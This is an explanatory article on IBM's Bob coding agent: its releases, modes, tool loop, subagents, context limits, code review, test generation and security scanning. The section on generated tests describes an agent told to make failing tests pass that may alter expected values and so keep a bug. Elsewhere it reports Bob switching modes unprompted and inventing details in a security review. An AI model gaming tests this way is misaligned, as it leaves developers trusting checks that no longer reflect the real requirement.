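# IBM Bob, the AI coding agent: how it works, how IBM staff use it and what the evidence shows

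## What is IBM Bob, and what did IBM release in July 2026?

IBM Bob is an AI coding agent that uses language models to write, test, review and update software step by step under a developer's supervision. IBM sells it mainly to large organisations, especially those that depend on old code: Java applications several versions behind, mainframe programs in COBOL (a business language from 1959), and programs in RPG, the usual language of IBM's midrange platform, IBM i. Individual developers can also buy it.

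IBM's documentation describes Bob as a partner for the software development lifecycle (SDLC), which runs from a program's first plan to its retirement and includes design, coding, testing, deployment, repairs and upgrades. *Hello from the Bob team*, an IBM post that accompanied the April 2026 launch, argued that writing a new function from a description was no longer the interesting problem. It said that most professional programming means finding the right place for a change in a system that has grown for years, and making that change while following the conventions of the surrounding code.

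### What a developer sees

Bob is an integrated development environment (IDE), the kind of application in which programmers do much of their work. An IDE combines a code editor with a file list, search, a debugger and a command line. According to TechChannel's *IBM Bob Is Here*, Bob is a fork of VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, meaning IBM built its own version from that editor's public source code.

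The main addition is a chat panel, where a developer can ask Bob in ordinary language to explain how a program calculates a discount, for example, or to add a field to a form. Bob reads the relevant files and shows its proposed edits as a comparison of old and new lines. By default, it asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command, but since V2 (June 2026) it can read and search files without asking.

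The developer also picks a mode, which determines what Bob may do in the session. In Ask mode, Bob can only read and explain. In Plan mode it produces a plan for a change, and in Agent mode it makes the change. V1, the spring 2026 version, had two more modes, one for connecting outside tools and one for coordinating larger jobs, which IBM later merged into these three. For unfamiliar code, the Bob team has consistently advised starting in Ask or Plan mode and letting Bob edit only once the work is clear.

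Bob underlines overly complex functions in purple, and hovering over one brings up a suggested rewrite. In what IBM calls literate coding, the developer writes a plain-language instruction where the code belongs, presses a key, and reviews the generated code in place. Bob Shell runs the same agent in a terminal, where scheduled scripts can also start it unattended.

### How a coding agent works

A language model is a statistical program that has learned from a very large body of text and code to predict how a given text continues. When given the description of a function, it continues with the function itself. It produces a probable continuation, which is usually but not always right and can vary. The Bob team warned in IBM's *Bob V2* that the same request to move a program to Java 21, made on two different days, can produce different approaches and different results.

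On its own, a model only returns text. A coding agent puts the model in a loop with software that can act on that text. Suppose a developer reports that an invoice program rounds tax wrongly. The agent software sends the model this report, along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request such as "search the project for the word tax". The software runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. In its next replies, the model may request to read one of the files, then to edit three lines, then to run the tests. If a test fails, the software sends back the error message, and the model can request another edit. The loop ends when the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call, or when the developer stops it.

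The model itself keeps no memory between turns of this loop. It works from the text it receives, and the context window limits how much text that can be. IBM's *Changelog* (2026) gives the limit as 200,000 tokens for V1 and 270,000 for V2, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Every file and search result added to the conversation takes up some of this space. When space runs short, Bob compacts the conversation into a shorter version, which can lose detail.

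A context window of 270,000 tokens is plenty for a small project, since it holds about 27,000 lines of code at roughly ten tokens per line. Mainframe applications are much larger. In *Bob meets the mainframe*, IBM's post on its mainframe package, Muschal, Dangeville and Liesche write that even a "small" slice of 200 programs runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. They add that models answer less reliably as the context grows, so a larger window would only partly help. An agent therefore has to be selective about what it reads. Much of Bob's design helps it do this, including the subagents (helper agents with their own context windows) introduced in V2.

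### What Bob replaced

Bob is IBM's second attempt at an AI product for programmers. The first was watsonx Code Assistant, a family of products. Olson announced the general version in *Code smarter, not harder*. It offered a chat panel and automatic code completion inside the developer's existing IDE, tools for explaining code and generating tests, and a guided process for upgrading Java applications. It ran on Granite, IBM's family of language models. A separate edition served mainframes, and from May 2024 IBM was developing another for RPG, using source code that customers donated for the purpose.

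The RPG edition shows why IBM changed course. *IBM Gets Bob 1.0 Off The Ground* (Woodie, 2026) reports that in early 2024 all models, including IBM's Granite, struggled with RPG, a proprietary language with little public code to learn from. By late 2025 the leading general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, could read, document and write it. There was then much less reason to use a specialised model, and IBM had not yet been able to sell its own widely. IBM then built Bob to use models from several suppliers, including Claude and its own Granite.

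TechTarget's *IBM Bob AI coding agent ships, HashiCorp AIOps previewed* says Bob replaces watsonx Code Assistant. IBM (2026) used softer wording in its launch release of 28 April, calling Bob "the evolution of IBM's code assistants" and promising that existing clients would "continue to be fully supported" and have "an adoption path to Bob". It gave no end date for the older product. Muschal and colleagues write that Bob's mainframe package "supersedes" the mainframe edition of watsonx Code Assistant, and IBM's *Documentation Index* for that package has one page on how the two differ and another on moving data dictionaries across. The old web address for watsonx Code Assistant now opens IBM's *AI coding agent and development partner for enterprises*, a page about Bob. A customer can reasonably read this as a replacement, with support for the older product continuing for now.

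When Bob went on sale, programmers could already choose among Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and many others, but IBM knew its customers' mainframe, IBM i and Java systems better than those rivals did. Jason Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that having its own tool would let IBM integrate more closely with such non-standard platforms and move faster. Andersen also saw a commercial motive, since IBM mostly sells back-end services and Bob gives it a product that developers use directly, though its features were not ahead of competitors'.

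### From an internal trial to V2

IBM says that 100 of its developers began using Bob in June 2025, which it treats as the tool's start. Nicoud, in *Meet Bob, a productivity tool that helps developers scale for enterprise*, an article on IBM's own site, also describes a start with 100 users but dates it to April. June fits the other evidence better, because Prickett Morgan (2025), in *Big Blue Converges IBM i RPG And System Z COBOL Code Assistants*, reported in October that Neel Sundaresan, IBM's general manager for automation and AI, had said that 6,000 developers had used the tool over the previous four months.

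IBM first announced Bob publicly on 7 October 2025, at its TechXchange conference. IBM (2025) described "Project Bob" as an "AI-first" IDE in private technical preview, with a waiting list for people outside the company. In the same release, IBM announced a partnership with Anthropic that would make Bob the first IBM product to integrate Claude.

Bob became generally available on 24 March 2026, five weeks before its press launch. IBM had given that as the planned date for Bob 1.0.0 in a product letter of 20 February, which The QSECOFR's *IBM Bob Launch Date Announced* (2026) reproduces. TechChannel confirms the date, and the first entry in IBM's changelog, for version 1.0.1, is also from March. At the press launch on 28 April, IBM announced "global availability" of Bob as an online service and reported more than 80,000 users among its own staff. Most accounts give 28 April as the release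 date.

V2 followed on 24 June. Until then, Bob's editor and Bob Shell had been built on two separate foundations, which got V1 out quickly but meant IBM had to build every improvement twice. For V2, the team wrote a single agent that contains the loop and does all the reasoning and code generation. The agent is surrounded by a shared layer that IBM calls the harness, which handles functions such as login and logging. The "clients", the interfaces developers use, sit on top. IBM had been rolling out the new features to its own developers in stages since early May.

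V2 was incomplete on release day because only the editor had moved to the new foundation. Woodie (2026), in *Big Blue Ships Bob 2.0 And Premium Package For IBM i*, noted in mid-July that IBM had still not shipped the new shell. Woodie also found the announcements confusing because IBM released the Premium Packages, paid additions for particular platforms, on the same day as V2 but announced them through a different channel without mentioning the new version.

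### The announcement of 9 July 2026

Bob had been on sale since March, and IBM's press announcement of 9 July promoted a new version that had already been available for fifteen days. IBM (2026) described the changes as "major updates". The only numbered release in July was 2.0.1, a small one with a unified login, an option to preview edits in the editor, and bug fixes.

The announcement listed subagents, parallel tool calls (several requests run at once), the usage and cost dashboard Bobalytics, and three Premium Packages, for IBM Z mainframes, IBM i and Java. IBM's companion post the same day also listed the shared agent and harness, background tasks, the reduction from five modes to three, and new hosting regions in Japan and Europe.

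Two of IBM's claims of novelty conflict with its earlier record. The announcement called Bobalytics "newly launched", but IBM's changelog lists it as a new feature for Enterprise plans in version 1.0.2, from April. IBM also wrote that Bob was bringing "AI-native application modernization" to its mainframes "for the first time". In August 2023, as Prickett Morgan recalls, IBM had previewed an AI assistant for turning mainframe COBOL into Java, which it later sold. The new package may well do the job better than that assistant.

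### Releases since July

IBM has kept to a schedule of roughly one feature release a month:

- **5 August:** Bob Shell moved to V2, as the team announced in IBM's *Bob Shell v2 leads this month's release* (2026).
- **August, version 2.1.0:** Bob gained tools for editing Office files and for searching IBM's product documentation.
- **31 August:** IBM (2026) added central policies for administrators and made Bob usable from other editors, including IntelliJ, Neovim and Zed.
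- **24 September:** IBM raised the number of Bobcoins, the units in which it charges for use, in its individual plans at the same price, according to IBM's *Blog* (2026).
- **30 September:** customers could run Bob on their own infrastructure, as Mishra and Sundaresan (2026), in *IBM Bob expands to self-hosted environments for sensitive and mission-critical enterprise software*, announced.
- **6 October:** IBM introduced Understand, a feature for analysing applications, in the IBM i package.
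- **October, version 2.3.0:** an experimental web search arrived, along with more ways to automate approvals.
- **4 November:** the team published an explanation of the model router, the part of Bob that decides which AI model handles a piece of work.

By November IBM was also advertising a fourth Premium Package, for DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into development and operations. V1 is no longer an option, because IBM set 30 September as the date when version 1.0.3 of the editor, the last of the V1 line, would stop working.

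## How does Bob carry out a programming task?

Suppose a developer takes over a customer portal whose original programmers have left, and tells Bob, "Find out how login works in this codebase and add a second factor." The second factor will be a six-digit code from a phone app, which users enter after their password. The portal is imaginary, but the tools, limits and defaults are those of Bob V2.

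### What the model receives

Bob puts several thousand tokens of other text in front of the developer's request: its core instructions (the system prompt), a definition of each tool the model may call, the project's rules, and the text of any skills, which are written procedures for particular kinds of job. IBM's *Create a new context window* measures this overhead in a sample travel-booking application. When a developer types only "Quickly say hi back.", the model receives about 8,500 tokens: 5,100 for tool definitions, 1,500 for the system prompt, 830 for rules, 454 for skills and 590 for the conversation itself.

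Bob sends all of this again on every turn, along with the conversation so far. In the same application, one request to list the project's files raised the conversation from 590 to about 4,200 tokens, while the fixed part did not change. IBM is still adjusting what Bob sends. In July it fixed a fault that had overloaded new tasks by sending a report on the project's changed files with every message. It did not start sending the model the name of the active mode until October.

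### From the request to a plan

The developer starts in Plan mode because they do not know the portal's code. IBM's *Plan and implement complex features* works through a comparable job, adding seat classes to the travel application. The developer first writes down what the feature should and should not do, which layers it touches (screens, server, database), any fixed constraints, and what counts as finished. The portal feature could count as finished when a user who has registered a phone cannot log in without a code. Bob fills gaps in a vague request with its own assumptions, which can be technically sound but not what the developer wanted.

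In Plan mode, the model is instructed to load a skill named `create-plan` first. It then explores the code with tools listed in IBM's *Tools*, including `glob`, which finds files by name, `grep`, which searches their contents, and `read_file`, which returns a file or a range of lines. Three more tools work with symbols, the named parts of a program such as functions. The model might request a `grep` for "password", get forty matching lines, and use `FindSymbol` to locate a function named `checkPassword`. A call to `FindReferencingSymbols` then returns every place that uses the function. This step is important when adding a second factor, because if a mobile interface that also calls `checkPassword` were overlooked, users could log in through it without the new check.

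Some questions can't be answered from the code, such as what should happen when a user loses their phone. The model asks the developer these questions by calling `ask_followup_question`, and the answer comes back as a tool result, as a file's contents would. Finally, the model writes the plan to Markdown files, which are plain text. Plan mode lets it edit only Markdown and other text files.

IBM tells developers to check the plan for steps that don't specify a file and for phrases such as "add as needed", which leave a decision unmade. In the seat-class example, the plan was vague about the colour for each class, so the developer had to ask for a revision. A similarly vague step in a login plan would be "handle wrong codes appropriately", which doesn't specify how many guesses an attacker gets.

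### Building the change, and when the loop ends

IBM advises opening a new conversation for the build. The developer switches to Agent mode, points Bob at the folder of plans and asks it to implement them. The new conversation doesn't include the earlier discussion, so Bob won't have any decisions that weren't written into the files.

For a job of this size, the model usually starts a checklist with `update_todo_list`. It changes the login function with `apply_diff`, which replaces particular lines. It creates new files with `write_file` and uses `execute_command` to install a library and run the tests. By default, the developer approves each edit and command and can roll any of them back. If an old test fails because it logs in with only a password, the model may request an edit to either the test or the new code.

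IBM says this cycle continues until the task is complete. In practice, the loop stops once the model replies without requesting a tool, whether or not the task is complete. A confident closing message is therefore weak evidence that the second factor works. IBM's *Context window management* includes the advice "Check the result with tests, not just Bob's reply."

In V2, the developer can correct Bob while it works. A new message joins a queue, and Bob takes it up when it finishes the current step. For example, the developer can tell Bob halfway through the build to use the company's existing text-message service, without cancelling anything.

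### Five modes become three

V1 also had Ask and Plan modes, but it split the actual work among Code, Advanced and Orchestrator. IBM's *Best practices*, as it stood in the V1 period, recommended Code for most daily work and Orchestrator for projects that needed several specialties. Advanced was for jobs that needed a browser or MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect an agent to outside tools and data). A developer therefore had to guess at the start which tools a job would need. In *V2 Power*, a set of exercises from IBM's customer success team, Murthy maps Code, Advanced and Orchestrator onto a single mode, Agent.

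IBM's *Modes* sets out the current division:

| Mode | When IBM advises it | Files Bob may edit | Commands | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Explanations, learning, analysis of existing code | None | No | Read-only |
| Plan | Before a new project or complex feature | Markdown and text files | No | Read-only |
| Agent | Features, fixes and restructuring | All | Yes | Read-only or full |

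The limits on each mode are less strict than the table suggests, because MCP tools are available in all three. In Ask mode, Bob cannot change the project's files, but it could still call a tool that changes an outside system, such as a ticket tracker, if the developer approves the call.

IBM tells the model that the user will review and approve the plan before switching modes, but it also describes Bob moving from Plan to Agent mode by itself once a plan is ready. In August, IBM fixed a fault that had caused needless switches, but a developer who wants to read the login plan before Bob carries it out should still keep edit approvals on. Ask mode has no tool for switching, so Bob cannot leave it unprompted.

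### Subagents, and what a summary leaves out

To find out how a program handles login, Bob may have to open dozens of files, most of them irrelevant. It can hand that search to a subagent. According to IBM's *Subagents*, Bob writes a description of the task and waits for the developer's approval. The subagent then works in its own context window with its own tools and returns only a summary.

Using a subagent reduces the amount of text the main agent has to process repeatedly. In a hypothetical case, a subagent reads 30 files of 2,000 tokens each, so 60,000 tokens enter its context window and perhaps 500 return to the main agent. If the main agent read the files itself, it would carry the extra 59,500 tokens through every later turn, which adds up to about 2.4 million tokens of repeated input over 40 turns.

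Bob has two types of subagent. An "explore" subagent can only read and runs on a lighter model, while a "general" subagent has all the tools and runs on the default model. IBM says Bob uses a subagent only when a task is self-contained, could fill the main conversation with irrelevant material, and can't be done with one or two direct tool calls.

However, the main agent then works from the subagent's summary instead of the code itself. If the subagent reports that every login passes through `checkPassword` but has overlooked an old mobile route, the main agent has no sign of the gap. The subagent's lighter model probably makes such omissions somewhat more likely. Unlike the main agent, the developer can open the subagent's tool calls in the chat to see which files it read. For a security change, it is sensible to have the main agent read the few files named in the summary before it edits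 them.

Information can also be lost when Bob gives a subagent a task. By default, the subagent receives none of the earlier conversation, so a constraint from ten messages ago reaches it only if Bob repeats it in the task description. Bob can pass on the whole history with the `fork_context` setting, but the subagent then starts with less free space in its context window.

Subagents can also work in parallel. *Introducing Workflows and Sub-Agents in IBM Bob v2*, a post on a developer's personal site, shows three of them writing Java tests at once, each using its own tokens. This fits IBM's warning, in its September guide to saving Bobcoins, that subagents do not always cost less and that several at once can cost more than doing the job directly. When work needs discussion, Bob can instead open a subtask, a separate conversation that the developer can read and join.

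### Parallel tool calls

V1 ran one tool at a time, so the model had to receive one file's contents before requesting the next file. In V2, the model can request several tools in one reply, and Bob runs them together.

Take five file reads and three searches, and suppose for illustration that each read takes 3 seconds and each search 5, including the model's time to request it. One after another, the times add up:

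5 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 30 seconds

If all eight calls run at the same time, they take about as long as the slowest one, or 5 seconds. This is seldom possible in real tasks, because the choice of files to read often depends on the search results. If the three searches run together, and then the five reads run together, the wait is 5 + 3 = 8 seconds.

IBM gives a similar figure, saying that a task that took around 30 seconds in V1 often finishes in under 10 in V2. It did not say what the task was or how often it ran the comparison. Murthy's exercises repeat the numbers without a new measurement, and outsiders can no longer easily check them because the V1 editor stopped working in September. The size of the gain is still plausible. Reading a local file takes a fraction of a second, so most of V1's delay probably came from calling the model eight times, and V2 needs only one or two calls for the same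 work.

The gain is largest while Bob is exploring, because reads run without approval. Bob shows approval prompts for edits and commands one at a time, even when the model requested several actions together, so progress then depends on how quickly the developer reads them.

V2 also changed how the model writes tool calls. In V1, the model had to write each call in XML, a text format that puts a named tag before and after each value, and include all the tags in its reply. V2 uses native tool calling, in which the model's interface has a place for structured requests. IBM says this uses fewer tokens for the same task but gives no percentage. Any saving on a call recurs on later turns, because old tool calls stay in the conversation and Bob sends them again each time.

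### When the context window fills up

Bob's context window grew from 200,000 to 270,000 tokens, an increase of 35 percent. Bob reserves about 20,000 tokens for the model's next reply and by default starts compacting the conversation at 90 percent of the limit, or 243,000 tokens. It keeps the system prompt, tool definitions, rules, skills and the most recent and relevant messages, and summarises or drops older messages.

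In the login task, an early remark such as "never write the codes to the log file" could disappear this way. It would survive in the project's rules, because compaction doesn't change them. In a plan file, it would at least remain on disk for Bob to reread. Since August, when an MCP tool returns more than the context window can hold, Bob saves the full output to disk and gives the model a shortened version with the file's location.

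IBM's advice suggests that the larger window matters less than its size implies. IBM warns that replies become less reliable well before the limit, and in its travel application it treats 19,400 tokens of conversation as a reasonable signal to start a new one. With overhead, that is about 28,000 tokens, a tenth of the window. A larger application will need more, and IBM presents the figure as a rule of thumb without measuring how quality falls. The extra 70,000 tokens mainly postpone compaction on long tasks, and a developer who follows the advice will rarely reach that point.

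### One agent behind several interfaces

The loop described so far runs in V2's shared agent, with the harness and the client (here the editor) around it. V1 lacked this division and had separate codebases for the editor and Bob Shell, which left the two clients with different features, as IBM's release notes show. The editor had skills from March 2026, but Bob Shell didn't get them until its V2 release in August. The first editor release included Orchestrator mode, but the first shell release didn't. After the move to a shared agent, both clients gained tools for Office files in the same month.

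The shared agent also makes it easier to use Bob from other companies' editors. Editors such as IntelliJ and Zed can connect to Bob through the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting editors to coding agents. The editor shows the conversation, permission dialogs and file comparisons. Bob supplies the models and tools and runs the commands, according to IBM's *ACP integration*. A company's own orchestration software can run Bob in the same way, according to IBM's *New in Bob* (2026).

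Bob is designed to behave identically in every client, and IBM says it does, but some details still differ. IBM's *Tools* for Bob Shell lists no symbol tools, and its Plan mode lacks the checklist tools available in the editor. A search for every caller of `checkPassword` may therefore go differently in the terminal, where the model would have to rely on `grep`. Woodie wrote in July that users found the rebuilt V2's answers more accurate and its self-correction better, but gave no figures.

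### Working in the terminal

The August version of Bob Shell has separate commands for `bob chat`, which opens a conversation, and `bob run`, which carries out one request unattended, for scripts and build systems. The shell and the editor now share a task history, so the developer could plan the second factor in the editor, type `/resume` in a terminal on the test server to continue, and return to the editor to review the changes. The shell also runs directly on z/OS, IBM's mainframe operating system.

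Unattended use suits small, well-defined jobs. If the portal's nightly build fails, a script can pass the error file to Bob and ask for an explanation, one of several examples in *The Power of IBM Bob Shell*. The script can also request the result as structured data, which includes token counts, cost and the number of tool calls. Since nobody is watching to stop the loop, it needs limits. IBM's *Mulai Bob Shell secara non-interaktif*, an Indonesian version of its guide to unattended runs, lists a maximum number of turns and a maximum spend in Bobcoins. According to the guide, an interactive session usually works better for complex tasks that need many tools.

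### Background tasks and literate coding

In the editor, the developer can do other work while Bob builds the login change. V2 can run several tasks at once, each with its own conversation and context, and a panel shows which are running, finished or waiting for an answer. Bob does not switch the developer's tab when a task finishes, and since August it can send a desktop notification when a task needs input. IBM does not say whether each task gets its own copy of the files, so it is safer to give simultaneous tasks different parts of the project.

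For a small change in a known place, a developer doesn't need the chat panel and can instead use literate coding, which means typing the request directly into the file. In IBM's *Use literate coding to generate code from comments*, the developer clicks on line 43 of a file in the travel application and types, in plain words, that the server is unreliable and the code needs retry logic. Bob reads the whole file, replaces the sentence with a loop that tries again after a failure, and shows the old and new lines in red and green.

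According to IBM's *Literate coding*, Bob writes the new code into the file before the developer accepts it. The developer can therefore test the code first, but the file already contains an unreviewed change. Literate coding is still a preview feature and works on one file at a time. It would suit a change inside an existing function, such as limiting wrong codes to five attempts, but not adding the whole second factor, which involves the screens, the server and the database.

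### Preparing a repository for Bob

How well Bob does the login task depends partly on the repository, which holds the project's code and supporting files. IBM gave advice on this in its April launch post, and most of it would help a new colleague as much as an agent.

Bob works by trial and error, so fast tests matter. If it runs the portal's tests ten times while building the second factor, a five-minute suite means 50 minutes of waiting and a one-minute suite means ten. IBM calls tests under a minute essential for this kind of work. It also warns against tests that fail at random, because the model may try to fix code that isn't broken. Bob has to infer the build and test commands unless they are written where it can find them. Automatic style checkers convey a team's conventions better than unwritten habits do, and even a short description of the architecture helps Bob decide where new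 code belongs.

IBM considers an `agents.md` file the most useful addition to a project. The file, kept in the top folder, describes the project's structure, key files and coding standards for a language model. Bob can draft it when the developer types `/init`. For the portal, it might record where the login code is and that every database change must work with the previous version.

The rules file has to stay short because Bob sends it with every turn. IBM measured 830 tokens of rules in its travel application, which adds up to about 33,000 tokens over 40 turns. IBM says the model's performance also declines when the file is longer than a couple of hundred lines, and suggests splitting the material by area of the project. The same post recommends asking Bob after each task to add what it learned to the rules or to a skill. A team that adds to the rules every time will soon have a long file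 again, so most of these lessons are better put in a skill, which Bob loads only when a task needs it.

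## How does Bob test and review code?

IBM opened its 9 July 2026 announcement by saying that 85 percent of "DevSecOps professionals surveyed" agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck in software development from writing code to reviewing and validating it. The footnote cites a survey published on 23 June by GitLab (2026), which sells a platform for storing, testing and releasing code. For the survey, the Harris Poll questioned 1,528 developers and technology buyers in six countries, which IT Brief Australia places in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. IBM's description of the sample is too narrow, since some respondents buy software and may never review code.

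Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement but did not report how long their reviews take. All About Industries' *AI Allows Companies to Write Code Faster than they Can Review It* words the statement slightly differently, giving "testing and validating" as the new bottleneck. Agreement with a ready-made statement is weaker evidence than measured waiting times, and GitLab sells tools for the stage it identifies as the problem.

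Other evidence supports this, though. In Madrona's *On to the Next Bottleneck*, a venture investor's 2026 survey of product and engineering leaders, 57 percent said bottlenecks had moved to the queue for code review, the most common answer. GitLab's respondents also spend only 16 percent of their working time writing new code, so a tool that wrote all of it instantly would save them at most 16 percent of that time. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, reports that 30 percent of developers have little or no trust in AI-generated code, and that the time developers save writing code often goes into checking it.

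### Bob Tips and cyclomatic complexity

Bob first checks code while the developer is still typing. A feature called Bob Tips starts with static analysis, in which an ordinary program examines code without running it. According to IBM's *Bob tips*, the program calculates two measures for every function in the open files. When a function crosses a threshold, Bob underlines it in purple and lists it in the Bob Findings panel. A language model then proposes a refactoring, a rewrite meant to simplify the code without changing what it does. Clicking "Fix with Bob" opens a chat about that function, where the developer can discuss the proposal and have Bob carry it out.

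One of the two measures is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. For ordinary code, it equals the number of decisions plus one. Take a function that calculates a delivery charge:

```python
def delivery_charge(total, abroad, express):
    if total >= 100:
        return 0
    if abroad:
        charge = 12
    else:
        charge = 8
    if express:
        charge = charge + 10
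    return charge
```

The function has three decisions, one for each `if`, so its complexity is 3 + 1 = 4. It has five routes, one for free delivery and four for the combinations of destination and speed, but only four are independent because the fifth recombines steps from the others. Bob treats a value of 10 or higher as too complex, so this function could gain five more decisions without Bob underlining it.

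The second measure, the maintainability index, is a score for how easy code is to read, test and extend. Bob flags functions that score 70 or below.

Neither measure shows whether the code is right. If free delivery should start at 150, the function above is wrong and still scores 4. A list of twelve cases, one for each month, would cross the threshold even though it is easy to read. The score is repeatable, but the model's proposed rewrite can vary and can accidentally change the function's behaviour. It is therefore worth having tests for a function before accepting a refactoring.

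### Reviewing a branch

Programmers usually make a change on a branch, a separate line of development, and merge it into the main version after a colleague has reviewed the differences. Bob can review them first with the `/review` command. As IBM described it at launch, the command compares uncommitted work (changes not yet saved to the project's history) with the latest commit, or with a branch if the developer names one.

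In a V1-era tutorial, IBM runs the command on a small server that looks up academic papers. Bob reads the changed files in full and, if an earlier version exists, runs `git diff` to list the differences. It then searches the project and its imported packages for related code. In the tutorial, Bob listed 12 findings in order of priority. The most serious was a placeholder file path left in the configuration. An unencrypted web address and a fragile way of reading XML ranked below it, and an overlong function and missing documentation were near the bottom.

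The developer opened the finding about the web address and clicked "Direct fix". Bob changed the address from HTTP to HTTPS, offered a choice of tests and compiled the project, and the finding disappeared from the panel. The successful build shows that the edited program compiles, but only a real request would show whether the paper service answers at the new address. The tutorial also doesn't compare Bob's review with a human review of the same code, so it doesn't show what Bob missed.

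V2 turned the review into a built-in workflow that can also submit its findings as structured feedback. Few sources document customers' experience of Bob's checking. One user on TrustRadius, a software review site, complained that complex syntax checking did not work, so less experienced developers needed additional code reviews. The same user found that Bob made it easier to train new staff in RPG.

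### Checking a change against an issue

Teams often record requests for changes as issues on GitHub, a site for hosting code. With the `--issue-coverage` option, `/review` takes the address of an issue and checks whether the local changes do everything requested in it.

Suppose the issue for the customer portal's second login factor lists three requirements: ask for a code after the password, lock the account after five wrong codes, and apply both rules to the mobile interface. A developer's branch implements the first two, but only on the website. A branch comparison might find nothing wrong, because every changed line works. Issue coverage should report that the mobile changes are missing, because Bob can compare the code with the issue's requirements.

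Its usefulness depends on how well the issue describes the job. If the issue doesn't mention that the mobile interface needs the same protection, Bob has no stated requirement to check. Since October 2026, developers have been able to search for any issue in the repository from the Review view. Before that, they could pick only from issues assigned to them.

### Generating unit tests

A unit test runs one small piece of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Developers can ask Bob for unit tests in any project, but the Premium Package for Java has a fixed workflow for them, which Talekar and Taylor describe in *Java Modernization*.

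To write unit tests, Bob first analyses the project and writes a strategy file, `UNITTEST.md`. The file lists the modules that need tests, the testing frameworks, the naming conventions, the target coverage (the share of the code that the tests should execute) and the exact commands for running the tests. The developer can then choose whole packages, single classes or individual methods, or limit the work to recently changed code. Bob writes the tests, runs them and keeps making corrections until they all pass. The tool JaCoCo measures coverage so that Bob can target untested code.

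Coverage measures how much code the tests run. Generated tests can contain incorrect expected results, and coverage does not detect this.

### How a generated test can protect a bug

Imagine a shop that gives 10 percent off orders of 100 dollars or more. A programmer once typed `>` where the rule needs `>=`:

```java
int discount(int total) {
    if (total > 100) {
        return total / 10;
    }
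    return 0;
}
```

A customer who spends exactly 100 dollars should get 10 dollars off and gets nothing. Now a model writes tests with only this code to go on. It works out what the function returns and records those values as the expected results:

```java
assertEquals(15, discount(150));
assertEquals(0, discount(100));
```

Both tests pass, and together they execute every line. But the second test is wrong, and it will fail when a developer corrects the comparison. Someone in a hurry, or an agent told to make the tests pass, may then put the bug back.

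Giving the model the shop's rule helps, but the instruction to fix failing tests could undo the benefit. Given the rule, the model should write a test that checks whether `discount(100)` returns 10. That test fails because the function returns 0. Talekar and Taylor write that every test prompt ends with an instruction to run the tests and fix the failures. The test will then pass whether the model corrects the function or changes the expected value to 0.

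Mutation testing, a stricter technique, would not catch the error. It makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. If it changed `>` to `>=`, the faulty test would fail, and this would count as a success even though the change fixes the program. Someone who knows the shop's rule has to check the expected values, especially at boundaries such as 100.

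Recording what the code does now is still useful before a large technical change. *Verified application modernization*, from Diffblue, which sells its own test generator, recommends unit tests when a team upgrades a framework because they show whether behaviour has stayed the same. During a Java upgrade, a team normally wants discounts to stay the same, mistakes included, so that it can correct the mistakes separately. It should label those tests as records of current behaviour so that nobody later takes them for the shop's rules.

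### Repairing vulnerable dependencies

Most programs rely on dependencies, which are libraries that other people wrote and maintain. When someone discovers a security flaw in a library, it usually receives a CVE number in a public catalogue, and the maintainers release a corrected version. Updating a project to that version can take as little as a one-line change. Moderne, the company behind the rule-based code-changing tool OpenRewrite, gives an example in its documentation where updating the Java library jackson-databind from version 2.13.0 to 2.13.4.2 removes four known vulnerabilities.

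Talekar and Taylor describe how Bob handles harder cases. It looks for warnings in the output of the build and of dependency scanners, including warnings about libraries that the project uses only indirectly. If programs must call the corrected version of a library differently, the upgrade breaks the build. Bob then groups the errors by cause, edits the affected calls across the project and rebuilds it. The model has instructions not to comment out code to get past an error, and it must ask before changing a dependency.

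IBM's pages differ on whether security repair is a separate workflow. Talekar and Taylor count it as one of five in the Java package, while IBM's *Workflows* documents four and leaves it out. IBM's post introducing the Premium Packages mentions repairs "during modernization workflows", which suggests that Bob makes them as part of other work.

IBM Community's *AI-Driven Security Vulnerability Remediation from Discovery to Pull Request* (2026) proposes a system that a company could build around Bob to take a security advisory through to a pull request, a formal proposal to merge a change. Bob would identify the affected applications, choose a repair and validate it. The product itself probably does not include this system.

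### Finding flaws in a company's own code

IBM sells the DevSecOps package to find mistakes in a company's own code, which a list of known vulnerabilities would not include. According to IBM's *Java modernization*, DevSecOps blocks risky packages while the agent writes, flags problems when the developer saves a file and runs deeper AI scans on request.

Bob can also scan code against a published standard. In an IBM tutorial, Bob checks the company's sample travel application against part of a list of security requirements from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Bob then produces a structured repair plan and a findings file that other security tools can read.

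The most detailed case comes from IBM's *Continuous code analysis at enterprise scale*, in which product manager Chris Buxton describes using Bob to examine two large repositories belonging to the company's Concert product. One flaw Bob found was an SQL injection vulnerability, which lets an attacker insert database commands into what should be ordinary data. The program copied a username from the caller's access key directly into a database query before checking who the caller was, so an attacker needed no account.

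SonarQube, a widely used code scanner, missed the flaw. Semgrep, another scanner, found it and rated its severity as medium. Bob rated it critical because the faulty line was in the code that guards every request. The security team confirmed the finding, and the fix was live within 24 hours.

Bob's advantage over Semgrep was in judging how serious the flaw was. That helps when a scanner returns hundreds of warnings, but this comparison covers only one flaw, which an IBM employee selected. A fair comparison would count all the real flaws and false alarms each tool reported. Buxton also used more than the `/review` command, leading Bob through the server code with four successive prompts that moved from the overall architecture to specific weaknesses. Vaguer requests produced only generic remarks. Bob invented some details, and its estimates of repair times were "wildly inaccurate".

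### Can a model usefully review code that a model wrote?

Bob can catch many mistakes when it reviews its own changes, even though a language model is checking a language model's work. A review in a new conversation starts without the assumptions that built up while the model was writing. It can also check things the first task didn't involve, such as other places that call a changed function. Many slips, such as a forgotten placeholder, are easy to see once a reader looks for them.

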